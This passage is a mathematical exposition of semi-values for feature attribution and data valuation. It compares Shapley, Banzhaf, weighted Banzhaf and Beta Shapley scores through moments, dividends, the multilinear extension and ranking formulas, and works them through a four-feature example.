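Since $t(1-t)$ never exceeds 1/4, $w_1$ is at most 1/2, and only the Banzhaf value reaches this limit. So no semi-value can put all the weight on size 1. The triangle also shows this, without an integral. If $p_0$ and $p_2$ are 0 for three features, all four weights for four features must be 0, because each of these nonnegative weights is a term in the sum for $p_0$ or $p_2$. But then $p_1$ for three features is 0 as well. We therefore can't always extend a score to more features, although we can always get a valid score for fewer by adding neighbouring weights.

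The restriction becomes severe as $n$ grows. With 101 features, no semi-value gives coalitions of exactly 50 other features more than 8% of the weight. Only the smallest and largest coalition sizes can have all the weight. The smallest has it all when $t = 0$, which scores each feature alone, and the largest has it all when $t = 1$, which is leave-one-out.

No probability measure on $t$ can put all the weight on a middle size, because that would require the features to be negatively correlated. For example, if the coalition must contain exactly one of two other features, the presence of one rules out the other. In a semi-value, the other features join independently once $t$ is known, so only the shared $t$ can correlate them. Both are likely to be present when $t$ is high and absent when it is low. The covariance of their presence is $m_2 - m_1^2$, the variance of $t$, which cannot be negative.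 The features in a small group can all be negatively correlated with one another, but infinitely many interchangeable features cannot.

For three features, this is the only extra condition. In size weights, it is $w_1^2 \le 4 w_0 w_2$, and two thirds of all possible size weights, by area, satisfy it. The corresponding share by volume is 30% for four features and less than one in a million for ten.

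A published example shows that size weights can satisfy the axioms without coming from a probability measure. Carreras and Giménez illustrate their results with a five-player rule whose coalition weights fall in equal steps, from 5/48 on the empty coalition to 1/48 on the coalition of all four others. These weights satisfy the four axioms for five players. Under them, a given other player is present with probability 5/12, and two given others are both present with probability 1/6. If a measure produced these weights, the two probabilities would be the means of $t$ and $t^2$. The variance of $t$ would then be negative, since 1/6 is less than the square of 5/12 (about 0.174), so no such measure exists.

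The correspondence also fails in the other direction, because several measures can give the same weights. For $n$ features, $p_s$ is the average of a polynomial in $t$ of degree $n-1$, and only the first $n-1$ moments affect it. At $n = 4$ these are the first three. The uniform measure has moments 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A measure that puts probability 1/2 on each of the two points

$$t = \frac12 \pm \frac{1}{2\sqrt3} \approx 0.211 \text{ and } 0.789$$

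has the same three. With four features, the Shapley value is therefore the plain average of the weighted Banzhaf values at those two points. In the example, A scores 4.14 at the lower point and 4.53 at the upper one, which average to 4.33. B scores 3.47 and 3.86, which average to 3.67. Numerical integration relies on the same coincidence. It ends at five features, where the fourth moment counts and is 1/5 for the uniform measure but 7/36 for the two-point measure. The size weights of the two-point measure are then 7/36, 8/36, 6/36, 8/36 and 7/36 instead of 1/5 each.

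These gaps matter for reading the literature because authors use "semi-value" in two senses, partly because of Dubey and colleagues. Their theorem covers games of every size, but they also use the term for a fixed set of players in a lemma leading to it, and many later papers adopt only the lemma's formula. Carreras and Giménez define semi-values this way, as does Fried (2026) in *What Semivalues Cannot See*. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), on scoring the nodes of a network, allows any probability distribution over coalition sizes, and *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), on scoring training data, starts from any collection of non-negative weights. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, keep the stricter sense. They call the fixed-$n$ scores probabilistic values and use "semi-value" only when the weights also satisfy consistency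 and so come from a measure.

For many results the difference doesn't matter. Any $n$ different values of $t$ give $n$ linearly independent sets of weights, so every set of size weights for $n$ features is a linear combination of weights that come from measures. A linear equation that holds for all semi-values in the strict sense therefore holds for all fixed-$n$ weights. Inequalities may not carry over, because some coefficients in the combination can be negative. For example, the upper limit of 1/2 on the weight of the middle size at $n = 3$ holds for all semi-values in the strict sense but not for all fixed-$n$ weights.

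### The multilinear extension

So far all the other features have shared one inclusion probability. Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension gives each feature its own. If feature $j$ is present with probability $q_j$, independently of the others, the expected worth of the random coalition is

$$V(q_1, \dots, q_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} q_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - q_j)$$

When every $q_j$ is 0 or 1, only one coalition can occur, and $V$ equals its worth. $V$ therefore extends the game from the corners of a cube to its interior. For a model, $V$ is the expected output when each feature $j$ is kept with probability $q_j$.

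$V$ is a straight line in each $q_i$ when the other probabilities are fixed. Its slope in that direction is the difference between having $i$ present for certain and having it absent for certain, which is the expected marginal contribution of $i$ to the random coalition of the others. Setting all the probabilities to $t$ puts us on the main diagonal of the cube, where the slope for A is the curve $g_A(t)$. Every semi-value is an average of such slopes:

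$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial q_i}(t, \dots, t)\, d\mu(t)$$

Owen proved the uniform case for the Shapley value in 1972. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) applied it to feature attribution, where each feature joins independently with the same probability and the Shapley value is an integral over that probability. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) also use it in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and warn against confusing the extension with the Owen value, a separate score for players in fixed groups. Li and colleagues use the general form, in which a semi-value is an expectation over the gradients of $V$.

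Semi-values depend on $V$ only through its slopes at points on the diagonal, and $\mu$ only sets how much each part of the diagonal counts. Two features with the same slope at every point of the diagonal, such as C and D, therefore score the same under every measure.

### A moment for each shared dividend

Every worth is a sum of dividends, the amounts that appear only when all members of a set are present, so a marginal contribution is such a sum as well. When $i$ joins $S$, the new dividends belong to exactly those sets $K$ that contain $i$ and whose other members are all in $S$:

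$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \sum_{\substack{K \ni i \\ K \setminus \{i\} \subseteq S}} d_K$$

If $K$ has $k$ members, its dividend appears only when the $k-1$ others have joined. For a given $t$ this has probability $t^{k-1}$, and averaging over $\mu$ turns it into the $(k-1)$th moment. The semi-value is therefore

$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \ni i} m_{|K|-1}\, d_K$$

Marichal and colleagues derive this form for groups of players and point out that the coefficients do not depend on $n$. Adding a feature changes all the coalition weights $p_s$, but a dividend shared by three features is multiplied by $m_2$ regardless of how many features the model has. Machine-learning papers usually call the dividends the Möbius transform. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses the corresponding formula for scores of groups of features.

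In the example, the dividend of A alone is 3. Among the pairs, AB has 5, AC and AD have 1 each, BC and BD have 8 each, and CD has 0. The triples ABC and ABD have −7 each, ACD has 6 and BCD has −8. The four features together have 2. For each feature, we can add up the dividends it shares in, size by size:

| | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | −8 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 21 | −22 | 2 |
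| C and D, each | 0 | 9 | −9 | 2 |
| Shapley coefficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf coefficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

B's Shapley value is 21/2 − 22/3 + 2/4 = 3.67, and its Banzhaf value is 21/2 − 22/4 + 2/8 = 5.25. Nearly all of the gap comes from the triples. B contributes no more when both C and D are present than when only one of them is, so its large contributions to pairs overlap, and the negative dividends of the triples correct for the double counting. The Banzhaf value applies less of this correction than the Shapley value. A's correction is smaller to begin with, so its score rises less and B overtakes it.

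The coefficients for single features and pairs are the same in both rows. If a model's game has no dividends for three or more features, its Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical, and every other semi-value whose measure has mean 1/2 equals them. The Shapley and Banzhaf values will therefore differ little on a nearly additive model.

A semi-value uses the dividends only through the row totals in the table, so changes that preserve these totals do not affect it. Fried gives the simplest case, in which the dividends of AB and CD rise by 1 and those of AC and BD fall by 1, so each feature gains 1 in one pair and loses 1 in another. In the example, the worth of AB rises from 8 to 9, CD rises from 0 to 1, AC falls from 4 to 3 and BD falls from 8 to 7, while all the other worths stay the same. AB used to tie with BC and BD as the best pair and is now the best on its own, yet every semi-value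 gives all four features the same scores as before. Such changes exist from four features upwards, and their number grows quickly. With ten features, a game has 1,023 free worths, and by Fried's formula the changes that leave every semi-value the same, whatever the choice of $\mu$, form a space of 932 dimensions.

### Why efficiency requires the uniform measure

The dividend form gives a second proof that the Shapley value is the only efficient semi-value. In the unanimity game of a set of $k$ features, the only dividend is 1, on the whole set, so each member scores $m_{k-1}$ and together they score $k\,m_{k-1}$. Efficiency requires a total of 1, hence

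$$m_{k-1} = \frac1k \qquad \text{for every } k$$

These are the moments of the uniform measure, because the integral of $t^{k-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/k$. Since the moments determine the measure, $\mu$ must be uniform.

The converse follows from the multilinear extension. Let $h(t) = V(t, \dots, t)$ be the expected worth when every feature joins with probability $t$. By the chain rule, the slope of $h$ is the sum of the slopes for the individual features, so under any measure the scores add up to

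$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = \int_0^1 h'(t)\, d\mu(t)$$

If $\mu$ is uniform, the integral is $h(1) - h(0)$, the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one.

The proof needs games of every size. For at most four features, the measure with half its probability at 0.211 and half at 0.789 also gives an efficient semi-value, because only the first three moments matter and they match those of the uniform measure. Efficiency first fails with five features, in the unanimity game, where the scores sum to 35/36 instead of 1.

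The sum of the scores counts the dividend of each set of $k$ features $k\,m_{k-1}$ times. Carreras and Giménez derive this factor by a different route. For the Banzhaf value, the factors are 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2 for sets of one to four features, which is why the scores in the example total 15 instead of 12. The triples' dividends sum to −16 but count as −12, which adds 4, and the full set's dividend of 2 counts as 1, which subtracts 1.

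How much the total can differ from the required total depends on how concentrated the measure is. Suppose adding a feature never lowers the worth, so that $h$ never falls. If $\mu$ has a density of at most $M$, then the total, which is the integral of $h'$ against $\mu$, is at most $M$ times $h(1) - h(0)$. For example, a measure spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 has density 2, so its scores add up to at most twice the required total. Dubey and colleagues prove a version of this bound for games in general, and show that without a bounded density no single limit holds for all games.

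The Banzhaf value's probability measure puts all its mass at 1/2, and the sum of its scores can grow without bound as features are added. For example, a game with 101 features might have a worth that jumps from 0 to 1 once more than half of them are present, roughly like a classifier that needs a majority of weak signals. A feature changes the worth only if exactly 50 of the other 100 are present, which has a probability of about 8% when each joins with probability 1/2. Each feature therefore scores about 0.08, and the 101 scores sum to about 8, although the full coalition is worth only 1. In games of this kind, the sum grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of features $n$.

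## The Banzhaf value, weighted Banzhaf values and the Beta family

The weighted Banzhaf values are the semi-values whose measure puts all its mass on a single inclusion probability $t$, with coalition weights $p_s = t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}$. The Banzhaf value has $t = 1/2$, while $t = 0$ scores each feature alone and $t = 1$ gives leave-one-out. Koster, Kurz and colleagues (2013), in *The Prediction value*, use the older game-theoretic names for these last two scores, the dictatorial index and the marginal index, and call the values in between binomial semivalues. They are binomial because the coalition size has a binomial distribution, with mean $(n-1)t$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{(n-1)t(1-t)}$.

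In the four-feature example, A's weighted Banzhaf value at each $t$ is the height of the curve $g_A(t) = 3 + 7t - 8t^2 + 2t^3$. The corresponding curves for the other features are

$$g_B(t) = 21t - 22t^2 + 2t^3$$

$$g_C(t) = g_D(t) = 9t - 9t^2 + 2t^3$$

At five values of $t$, the scores are:

| $t$ | A | B | C and D, each | Sum of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (feature alone) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
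| 0.2 | 4.10 | 3.34 | 1.46 | 10.34 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 4.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 4.50 | 3.74 | 2.46 | 13.18 |
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

B has the highest score only for middle values of $t$. As $t$ increases, the sum of the scores rises above 12, the worth of the full coalition, and then falls back below it. The sum happens to equal 12 at $t \approx 0.27$ and $t \approx 0.87$, so a correct total in one game is no evidence that a score is efficient.

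### When the inclusion probability is uncertain

Someone unsure which $t$ to use might average over the possibilities. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, compare two ways of doing so. In the first, each feature has its own inclusion probability, and averaging over these independently and uniformly gives the Banzhaf value again. This is because the multilinear extension is linear in each probability, so its average over the interval from 0 to 1 equals its value at 1/2. In the second, all features share one probability, and averaging over it uniformly gives the Shapley value.

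The Beta Shapley values keep the shared probability but let some values of $t$ count for more than others. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, proposed them a year before *WeightedSHAP*, for data valuation, which scores each training example by what it adds to the performance of the trained model. The players are then examples instead of features, but the weights work in the same way. The measure is a Beta distribution with density proportional to

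$$t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$$

for two positive parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With both equal to 1 the density is flat and we get the Shapley value. Raising $\alpha$ moves the mass towards 0 and so favours small coalitions, and raising $\beta$ moves it towards 1. The integral for the coalition weights has a closed form:

$$p_s = \frac{\beta(\beta+1)\cdots(\beta+s-1)\;\cdot\;\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+n-2-s)}{(\alpha+\beta)(\alpha+\beta+1)\cdots(\alpha+\beta+n-2)}$$

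When the parameters are whole numbers, an urn produces the same probabilities. The urn starts with $\beta$ balls marked "in" and $\alpha$ balls marked "out". For each other feature in turn, we draw a ball at random, and the feature joins if the ball is marked "in". We then return the ball with one more of the same kind, so each feature that joins makes the next one more likely to join. Starting with one ball of each kind gives the Shapley value.

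The coalition size now has a beta-binomial distribution with mean $(n-1)\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. For Beta(4, 1) and three other features, sizes 0 to 3 have weights 20/35, 10/35, 4/35 and 1/35, which gives A 3.92, B 2.79, and C and D 1.26 each. Beta(1, 4) reverses the order of the weights and gives A 4.41, B 3.28, and C and D 2.34 each.

The other values in this section are limits of the Beta family. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow together in a fixed ratio, the mass concentrates at a single point and the score approaches a weighted Banzhaf value. That point is 1/2 when $\alpha = \beta$. In the example, A leads B under the Shapley value, the two tie at 4.57 under Beta(3, 3), and B leads when the two parameters are equal and larger than 3. If $\beta$ alone grows, the score approaches leave-one-out, but more slowly when there are more features. Under Beta(1, $\beta$), the coalition of all other features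 has weight $\beta/(\beta+n-1)$. Under Beta(1, 16), this weight is 84% with three other features and 14% with a hundred.

The members differ much more in a large model than in the four-feature example. With 100 other features, the coalition sizes are distributed as follows:

| Member | Measure | Distribution of size | Mean size | Standard deviation | Weight on sizes 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
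| Feature alone | all at 0 | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $t = 0.2$ | all at 0.2 | binomial | 20 | 4 | under 0.001% |
| Beta(4, 1) | Beta with mean 0.2 | beta-binomial | 20 | 16.7 | 11% |
| Shapley | uniform | uniform | 50 | 29.2 | 21% |
| Banzhaf | all at 1/2 | binomial | 50 | 5 | 96% |
| Beta(1, 4) | Beta with mean 0.8 | beta-binomial | 80 | 16.7 | 11% |
| Leave-one-out | all at 1 | always 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

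The gap between the binomial and beta-binomial rows widens as features are added. As a share of the other features, the standard deviation of a binomial coalition size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, while that of a beta-binomial size approaches the standard deviation of $t$. In an image model with 10,000 other pixels, about 95% of the Banzhaf value's weight falls on coalitions that contain between 49% and 51% of them, compared with about 2% of the Shapley value's.

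Kwon and Zou favour small coalitions because one more example hardly changes a model that already has plenty of data, so the differences at large sizes are mostly noise. This reasoning does not automatically apply to features. For example, C and D each add nothing alone, but each adds 2 when it joins the other three features.

### Parameters and indices that differ between papers

Statistics textbooks usually write the Beta($a$, $b$) density as proportional to $t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}$, so a large first parameter means a large $t$. Kwon and Zou reverse the two parameters, and Li and colleagues follow them in *TreeGrad-Ranker*. If the parameters of Beta(16, 1)-Shapley are passed to a standard random-number library in the order written, the sampled coalitions will be nearly full instead of nearly empty. In the example, this would change the scores of A, B and C from 3.36, 1.09 and 0.47 to 4.16,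 1.89 and 2.15, moving B from second place to last. The mean of $t$ is a quick check on the order, since it should be $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ in Kwon and Zou's convention.

The weight of a single coalition should be distinguished from the total weight of all coalitions of that size. In the Shapley value with four features, for example, each coalition of one other feature has weight 1/12. There are three such coalitions, so together they have a total weight of 1/4.

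- Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, count sizes from 0 and write the size weight, $w_1 = 1/4$.
- Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, count the scored player as well, so the index is 2, and write the coalition weight, 1/12.
- Kwon and Zou also use index 2, but their weights sum to $n$ instead of 1, so the coalition weight becomes 1/3 and the size weight becomes 1.

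All of these describe the same score, but copying a formula from one paper into code written for another can shift the weights by one coalition size without raising an error.

The names vary too. Kwon and Zou use "semivalue" even more loosely than the fixed-$n$ sense, since they allow negative weights. Marichal and Mathonet use "weighted Banzhaf value" for a score in which every player has a separate inclusion probability. They show that this score satisfies the symmetry axiom only if all the probabilities are equal, and Li and Yu reserve the name for that case. Li and colleagues call a semi-value "symmetric" if its size weights are the same in reverse order, as they are for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$). This property is different from the symmetry axiom, which every semi-value satisfies.

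### Merging two features

One axiom picks out $t = 1/2$ from all the possible measures. Analysts sometimes treat two columns as one feature, latitude and longitude for instance, so that both are present or both absent. Write $v^{ij}$ for the game in which $i$ and $j$ have merged into a single player $ij$. The 2-efficiency axiom requires the merged player to score exactly what the two scored before:

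$$\phi_{ij}(v^{ij}) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_j(v)$$

Suppose A and B merge in the example. Together they add 8 to the empty set, 10 to C, 10 to D and 12 to CD. The Banzhaf value of the pair is the average of these, 10, which equals the sum of their separate Banzhaf values, 4.75 + 5.25. The Shapley value of the pair is also 10, from (8 + 10 + 12)/3, but their separate Shapley values sum to only 8.

No other semi-value has this property, as the moments show. In the unanimity game of $k$ features that include $i$ and $j$, each member scores $m_{k-1}$. Merging $i$ and $j$ gives a unanimity game of $k-1$ players, in which the merged player scores $m_{k-2}$. The axiom therefore requires $2m_{k-1} = m_{k-2}$ for every $k \ge 2$. Since $m_0 = 1$, the moments must be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and only the measure with all its mass at 1/2 has these moments. Conversely, with these moments the axiom holds in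 every unanimity game, and so by linearity in every game.

*The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games* (Haimanko, 2017) traces the merging property to a 1988 characterisation by Lehrer, who required only that no two players lose by merging. For a linear score on all games, this means that merging leaves the two players' total score unchanged, because the inequality must still hold when the sign of every coalition's worth is reversed.

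The axiom covers only pairs. Once A and B have merged, C's Banzhaf score falls from 2.5 to 1, because C now adds something only when the pair is present. Merging C into the pair as well gives a group with a score of 11, while the three original scores add up to 12.5. Summing the Banzhaf scores of the columns of a one-hot encoded variable with ten columns does not give the score of that variable.

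Haimanko studies a second property that singles out the Banzhaf value, a property Guillermo Owen introduced in 1978. Suppose a model first turns separate groups of features into yes-or-no signals and then computes its output from those signals, and that within each group, a coalition switches the signal on exactly when the rest of the group would not. A feature's Banzhaf score in the whole model is then its score within its group multiplied by the score of the signal. For example, if the signal is a majority vote of three features, each feature decides the vote with probability 1/2. If the signal scores 5, each feature therefore scores 2.5.

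This is the chain rule for the slopes of the multilinear extension, and it works because a signal of this kind is on with probability 1/2 when each feature is present with probability 1/2. At $t = 0.2$ the majority signal is on with probability 0.104, so the outer slope would have to be taken at 0.104 instead of 0.2, the point that defines the score. The ends $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ also pass the test, but all three voters score 0 there. Haimanko excludes such cases by requiring a non-zero score in every non-zero game where adding players never lowers the worth.

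### The difference between two averages

The weighted Banzhaf values have a simpler description than an average of marginal contributions. Let all $n$ features, including $i$, join a random coalition $S$ independently with probability $t$. Then

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \notin S]$$

This is the expected output of the model with the feature minus the expected output without it. For the Banzhaf value, both terms are plain averages. The eight coalitions that contain A have an average worth of 7.75 and the eight without A have an average worth of 3, so the Banzhaf value of A is 4.75. In statistics, this is the main effect of A in an experiment that tries every combination of the four features.

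Koster and colleagues use the right-hand side to define a value for any distribution over coalitions, which they call the prediction value because it measures how much our expectation of the worth changes when we learn whether $i$ is in the coalition. They prove that a semi-value is the prediction value for some distribution exactly when it is a weighted Banzhaf value with $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. With three or more features, the Shapley value is not the prediction value for any distribution.

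The proof compares coefficients. On the right-hand side, the coefficient of $v(S \cup \{i\})$ is the probability that the others form $S$ given that $i$ is present, and the coefficient of $v(S)$ is minus the probability that they form $S$ given that $i$ is absent. In a semi-value both probabilities equal $p_s$, so the presence of $i$ must be independent of which other features are present. This must hold for every feature, so all features join independently, and because the weights depend only on coalition size, they all join with the same probability $t$. The values $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ are excluded because one of the conditional averages would be over coalitions that never occur.

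The error from ignoring this condition can be large. Suppose we draw $t$ uniformly, let every feature join with that probability, and then subtract the average worth without A from the average worth with A. This gives 7.4 instead of the Shapley value of 4.33. A is more likely to be present when $t$ is high, and so are B, C and D, so A gets credit for them. A fifth feature that never changes any worth would score 4.4 by the same method, slightly more than A's true Shapley value. The correct procedure takes the difference at each $t$ and then averages over $t$.

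Koster and colleagues give such credit deliberately, because they want to measure information as well as influence. They computed prediction values from 2,720 votes in the Dutch Parliament between 2008 and 2010. Verdonk, a party with one seat, always voted the same way as the SP, which had 25. Verdonk's Banzhaf value is 0.013 and the SP's is 0.306, but both have a prediction value of 0.217, because knowing either party's vote in advance was equally useful for predicting the outcome. When we hide features at random to explain a model, however, the correlation comes from our own sampling scheme, so such credit is meaningless.

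The identity also lets us use each coalition we evaluate for every feature, because the coalition belongs to one of that feature's two averages. Li and Yu base an estimator for weighted Banzhaf values on this identity.

### Scores as slopes of a linear fit

A further description treats the scores as a summary of the whole game. Approximate $v$ by a function that gives each feature a fixed amount:

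$$g(S) = c_0 + \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

and choose the coefficients to minimise the squared error summed over all $2^n$ coalitions, all counted equally. As Marichal and Mathonet recount, Hammer and Holzman showed in 1992 that the best slopes $c_i$ are the Banzhaf values. The difference of averages explains the result. Across all coalitions, the presence of one feature is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so each slope in the joint fit is the same as in a regression on that feature alone, and the slope on a single yes-or-no variable is a difference between two averages.

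In the example, the best fit has slopes 4.75, 5.25, 2.5 and 2.5 and an intercept of −2.125. It explains 84% of the variance of the sixteen worths. The fitted value rises by 15, the Banzhaf total, from −2.125 for the empty coalition to 12.875 for the full one. The fit is not required to match the actual worth of either coalition.

If we weight each coalition $S$ by $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|}$, its probability when each feature is included independently with probability $t$, the slopes become weighted Banzhaf values. Ding and colleagues had already solved this weighted problem, and Marichal and Mathonet build on their work. With $t = 0.2$, the fit is closest for small coalitions and explains 69% of the variance under those weights. With $t = 0.8$, it explains 81%.

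Li and colleagues extend the idea to every set of size weights. In their result, a coalition of $k$ features has the regression weight

$$\eta_k = p_{k-1} + p_k \qquad \text{for } 1 \le k \le n-1$$

and the empty and full coalitions may have any non-negative weights. The slopes of the best fit are then the scores plus a constant that is the same for all features, so the two rankings agree even where the values differ.

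To see why, compare two features $i$ and $j$. In the best fit, the weighted errors sum to zero over the coalitions that contain $i$, and also over those that contain $j$. Subtracting one condition from the other removes the coalitions that contain both. What remains is a sum over the sets $T$ of the other $n-2$ features, each extended by $i$ or by $j$:

$$(c_i - c_j)\sum_T \eta_{|T|+1} = \sum_T \eta_{|T|+1}\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big]$$

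The difference between two scores has the same form:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_T \big(p_{|T|} + p_{|T|+1}\big)\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big]$$

With the weights above, the right-hand sides are equal. The $\eta_{|T|+1}$ add up to 1 because their sum includes the weight of every coalition of other features once. Hence $c_i - c_j = \phi_i - \phi_j$. The weights of the empty and full coalitions can be chosen freely because these coalitions don't appear in the comparison.

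For the Shapley value with four features, the regression weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for coalitions of one, two and three features. If the empty and full coalitions have weight 0, the slopes in the example are 5.83, 5.17, 3.5 and 3.5, each exactly 1.5 above the Shapley value. If the fit must instead be exact for those two coalitions, the constant is 0, the slopes sum to 12, and they equal the Shapley values. Charnes and colleagues proved this constrained result in 1988, and the regression estimators for SHAP are based on it.

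Choosing a semi-value means choosing which coalitions a linear approximation of the model should match most closely. Li and colleagues add that, among all sets of $k$ features, the $k$ with the highest scores give the largest difference between the approximation's value for the chosen features and its value for the rest. Whether they are also a good choice for the model itself depends on how well the approximation fits. In the example, the Banzhaf fit gives B alone 3.1, though its worth is 0, and BC 5.6, though its worth is 8.

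## When two semi-values put features in a different order

Changing the weights changes the scores, but it changes the ranking only if two features swap places. In *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to game-theoretic scores for explaining models, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call the choice between such scores an understudied problem. How that choice affects rankings follows largely from the formula for the difference between two features' scores, which the linear-fit argument above used without proof.

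### The difference between two scores

Take two features $i$ and $j$, and a coalition $T$ of $s$ features that contains neither. Feature $i$ can join $T$ by itself, or it can join after $j$. Together these two cases add the following to the score of $i$:

$$p_s\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big] + p_{s+1}\big[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big]$$

The score of $j$ contains the same expression with $i$ and $j$ exchanged. When we subtract one from the other, $v(T)$ and $v(T \cup \{i,j\})$ cancel. The worths of $T \cup \{i\}$ and $T \cup \{j\}$ each appear twice, once with $p_s$ and once with $p_{s+1}$. Summing over all $T$ gives

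$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni i,j} \big(p_{|T|} + p_{|T|+1}\big)\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big]$$

Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, prove the formula this way and call it well known. The bracket is the change in worth when $i$ replaces $j$ in a coalition of fixed size. Coalitions that contain both features, or neither, do not affect which of the two ranks higher.

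The coefficients also have a simple meaning. By the Pascal triangle formula, $p_s + p_{s+1}$ for $n$ features is the weight $p_s$ that the same semi-value has for $n-1$ features. Let $D_s$ be the average of the bracket over all coalitions $T$ of size $s$. Then

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{s=0}^{n-2} w_s^{(n-1)} D_s$$

where $w_s^{(n-1)}$ is the size weight for $n-1$ features. The Shapley value therefore gives each of the $n-1$ averages the same weight, and the Banzhaf value gives them binomial weights. With four features, the weights are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for Shapley, and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for Banzhaf.

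In the four-feature example, A alone is worth 3 and B alone is worth 0, so $D_0 = 3$. Replacing B with A lowers the worth from 8 to 4 when only one of C and D is present, so $D_1 = -4$. It raises the worth from 8 to 11 when both are present, so $D_2 = 3$. A's score minus B's is therefore (3 − 4 + 3)/3 = 0.67 under the Shapley value and 3/4 − 4/2 + 3/4 = −0.5 under the Banzhaf value. Subtracting the scores directly gives the same results, 4.33 − 3.67 and 4.75 − 5.25.

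The two sets of weights differ most for the smallest and largest coalitions. With eight features, the comparison of $i$ alone with $j$ alone has a weight of 1/7 under the Shapley value and 1/64 under the Banzhaf value. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* reports a similar effect for training examples. Changing how the game treats very small coalitions moved many examples a long way in the Shapley ranking but hardly affected the Banzhaf ranking. Changing the performance measure instead, in ways that also affected larger coalitions, made the two rankings about equally unstable.

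### Ranking by worth instead of by marginal contribution

Bubboloni and Moretti show that features can be ranked without computing marginal contributions, by summing the worths of the coalitions that contain each feature, with weight $p_{s-1} + p_s$ on coalitions of $s$ features. The difference between two features' sums equals the difference between their scores. Li and colleagues use the same weights in their linear fit, and Bubboloni and Moretti prove that no other weights work for all games, except that the weight on the full coalition is arbitrary.

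The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so it ranks features by the average worth of the coalitions that contain them. In the example, this average is 8 for B, 7.75 for A, and 6.625 for C and D.

For the Shapley value, a feature's score is the average worth of the coalitions of $s$ features that contain it, divided by $n - s$ and summed over $s = 1$ to $n-1$. A gets 3/3 + 5.33/2 + 10.33/1 = 14, B gets 0/3 + 8/2 + 9.33/1 = 13.33, and C and D get 11.67 each. Dividing by $n - s$ gives large coalitions more weight. Most features are in most large coalitions, so their averages differ little there, and the extra weight doesn't bias the score towards features that matter when added late.

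### When the order cannot change

With two features, the only possible $T$ is the empty coalition. The difference between the two features' attributions is $v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$ under every semi-value, so all semi-values put the features in the same order.

With three features, there are two averages, $D_0$ and $D_1$, with weights $1 - m_1$ and $m_1$, where $m_1$ is the mean of the measure. This mean is 1/2 for both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value, so both give the same difference in score between any two features. The two sets of scores therefore differ by a constant, as Bubboloni and Moretti also show. Only the coefficient of the dividend of all three features differs, 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf, so each Shapley score equals the Banzhaf score plus 1/12 of that dividend.

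Naudot and colleagues' example of the Banzhaf value violating efficiency illustrates this. In their three-feature game, the worth is 0 for the empty coalition, for the first feature alone and for all three features together, and 1 for every other coalition. The Banzhaf values are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The dividend of the full set is −1, so each Shapley value is 1/12 lower, which gives −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Shapley values sum to 0, as efficiency requires, and put the features in the same order as the Banzhaf values.

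Semi-values with different means can put even three features in a different order. Suppose a model's worth rises by 1 when two features are both present, and by 0.4 when a third is present. Each of the first two scores $t$ at inclusion probability $t$, and the third always scores 0.4, so the order changes at $t = 0.4$.

The order of $n$ features depends only on the first $n-2$ moments of the measure, because comparing two features uses the weights for $n-1$ features. The $(n-1)$th moment affects only the weight on the dividend of the full set, which changes every score by the same amount. The two-point measure at 0.211 and 0.789 has the same first three moments as the uniform measure, so it ranks up to five features in the same order as the Shapley value.

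For larger models, comparing two features within each coalition size can be enough to determine their order. If none of $D_0, \dots, D_{n-2}$ is negative, no semi-value ranks $j$ above $i$. In the example, the three averages for A against C are 3, 2 and 2, so every semi-value ranks A above C.

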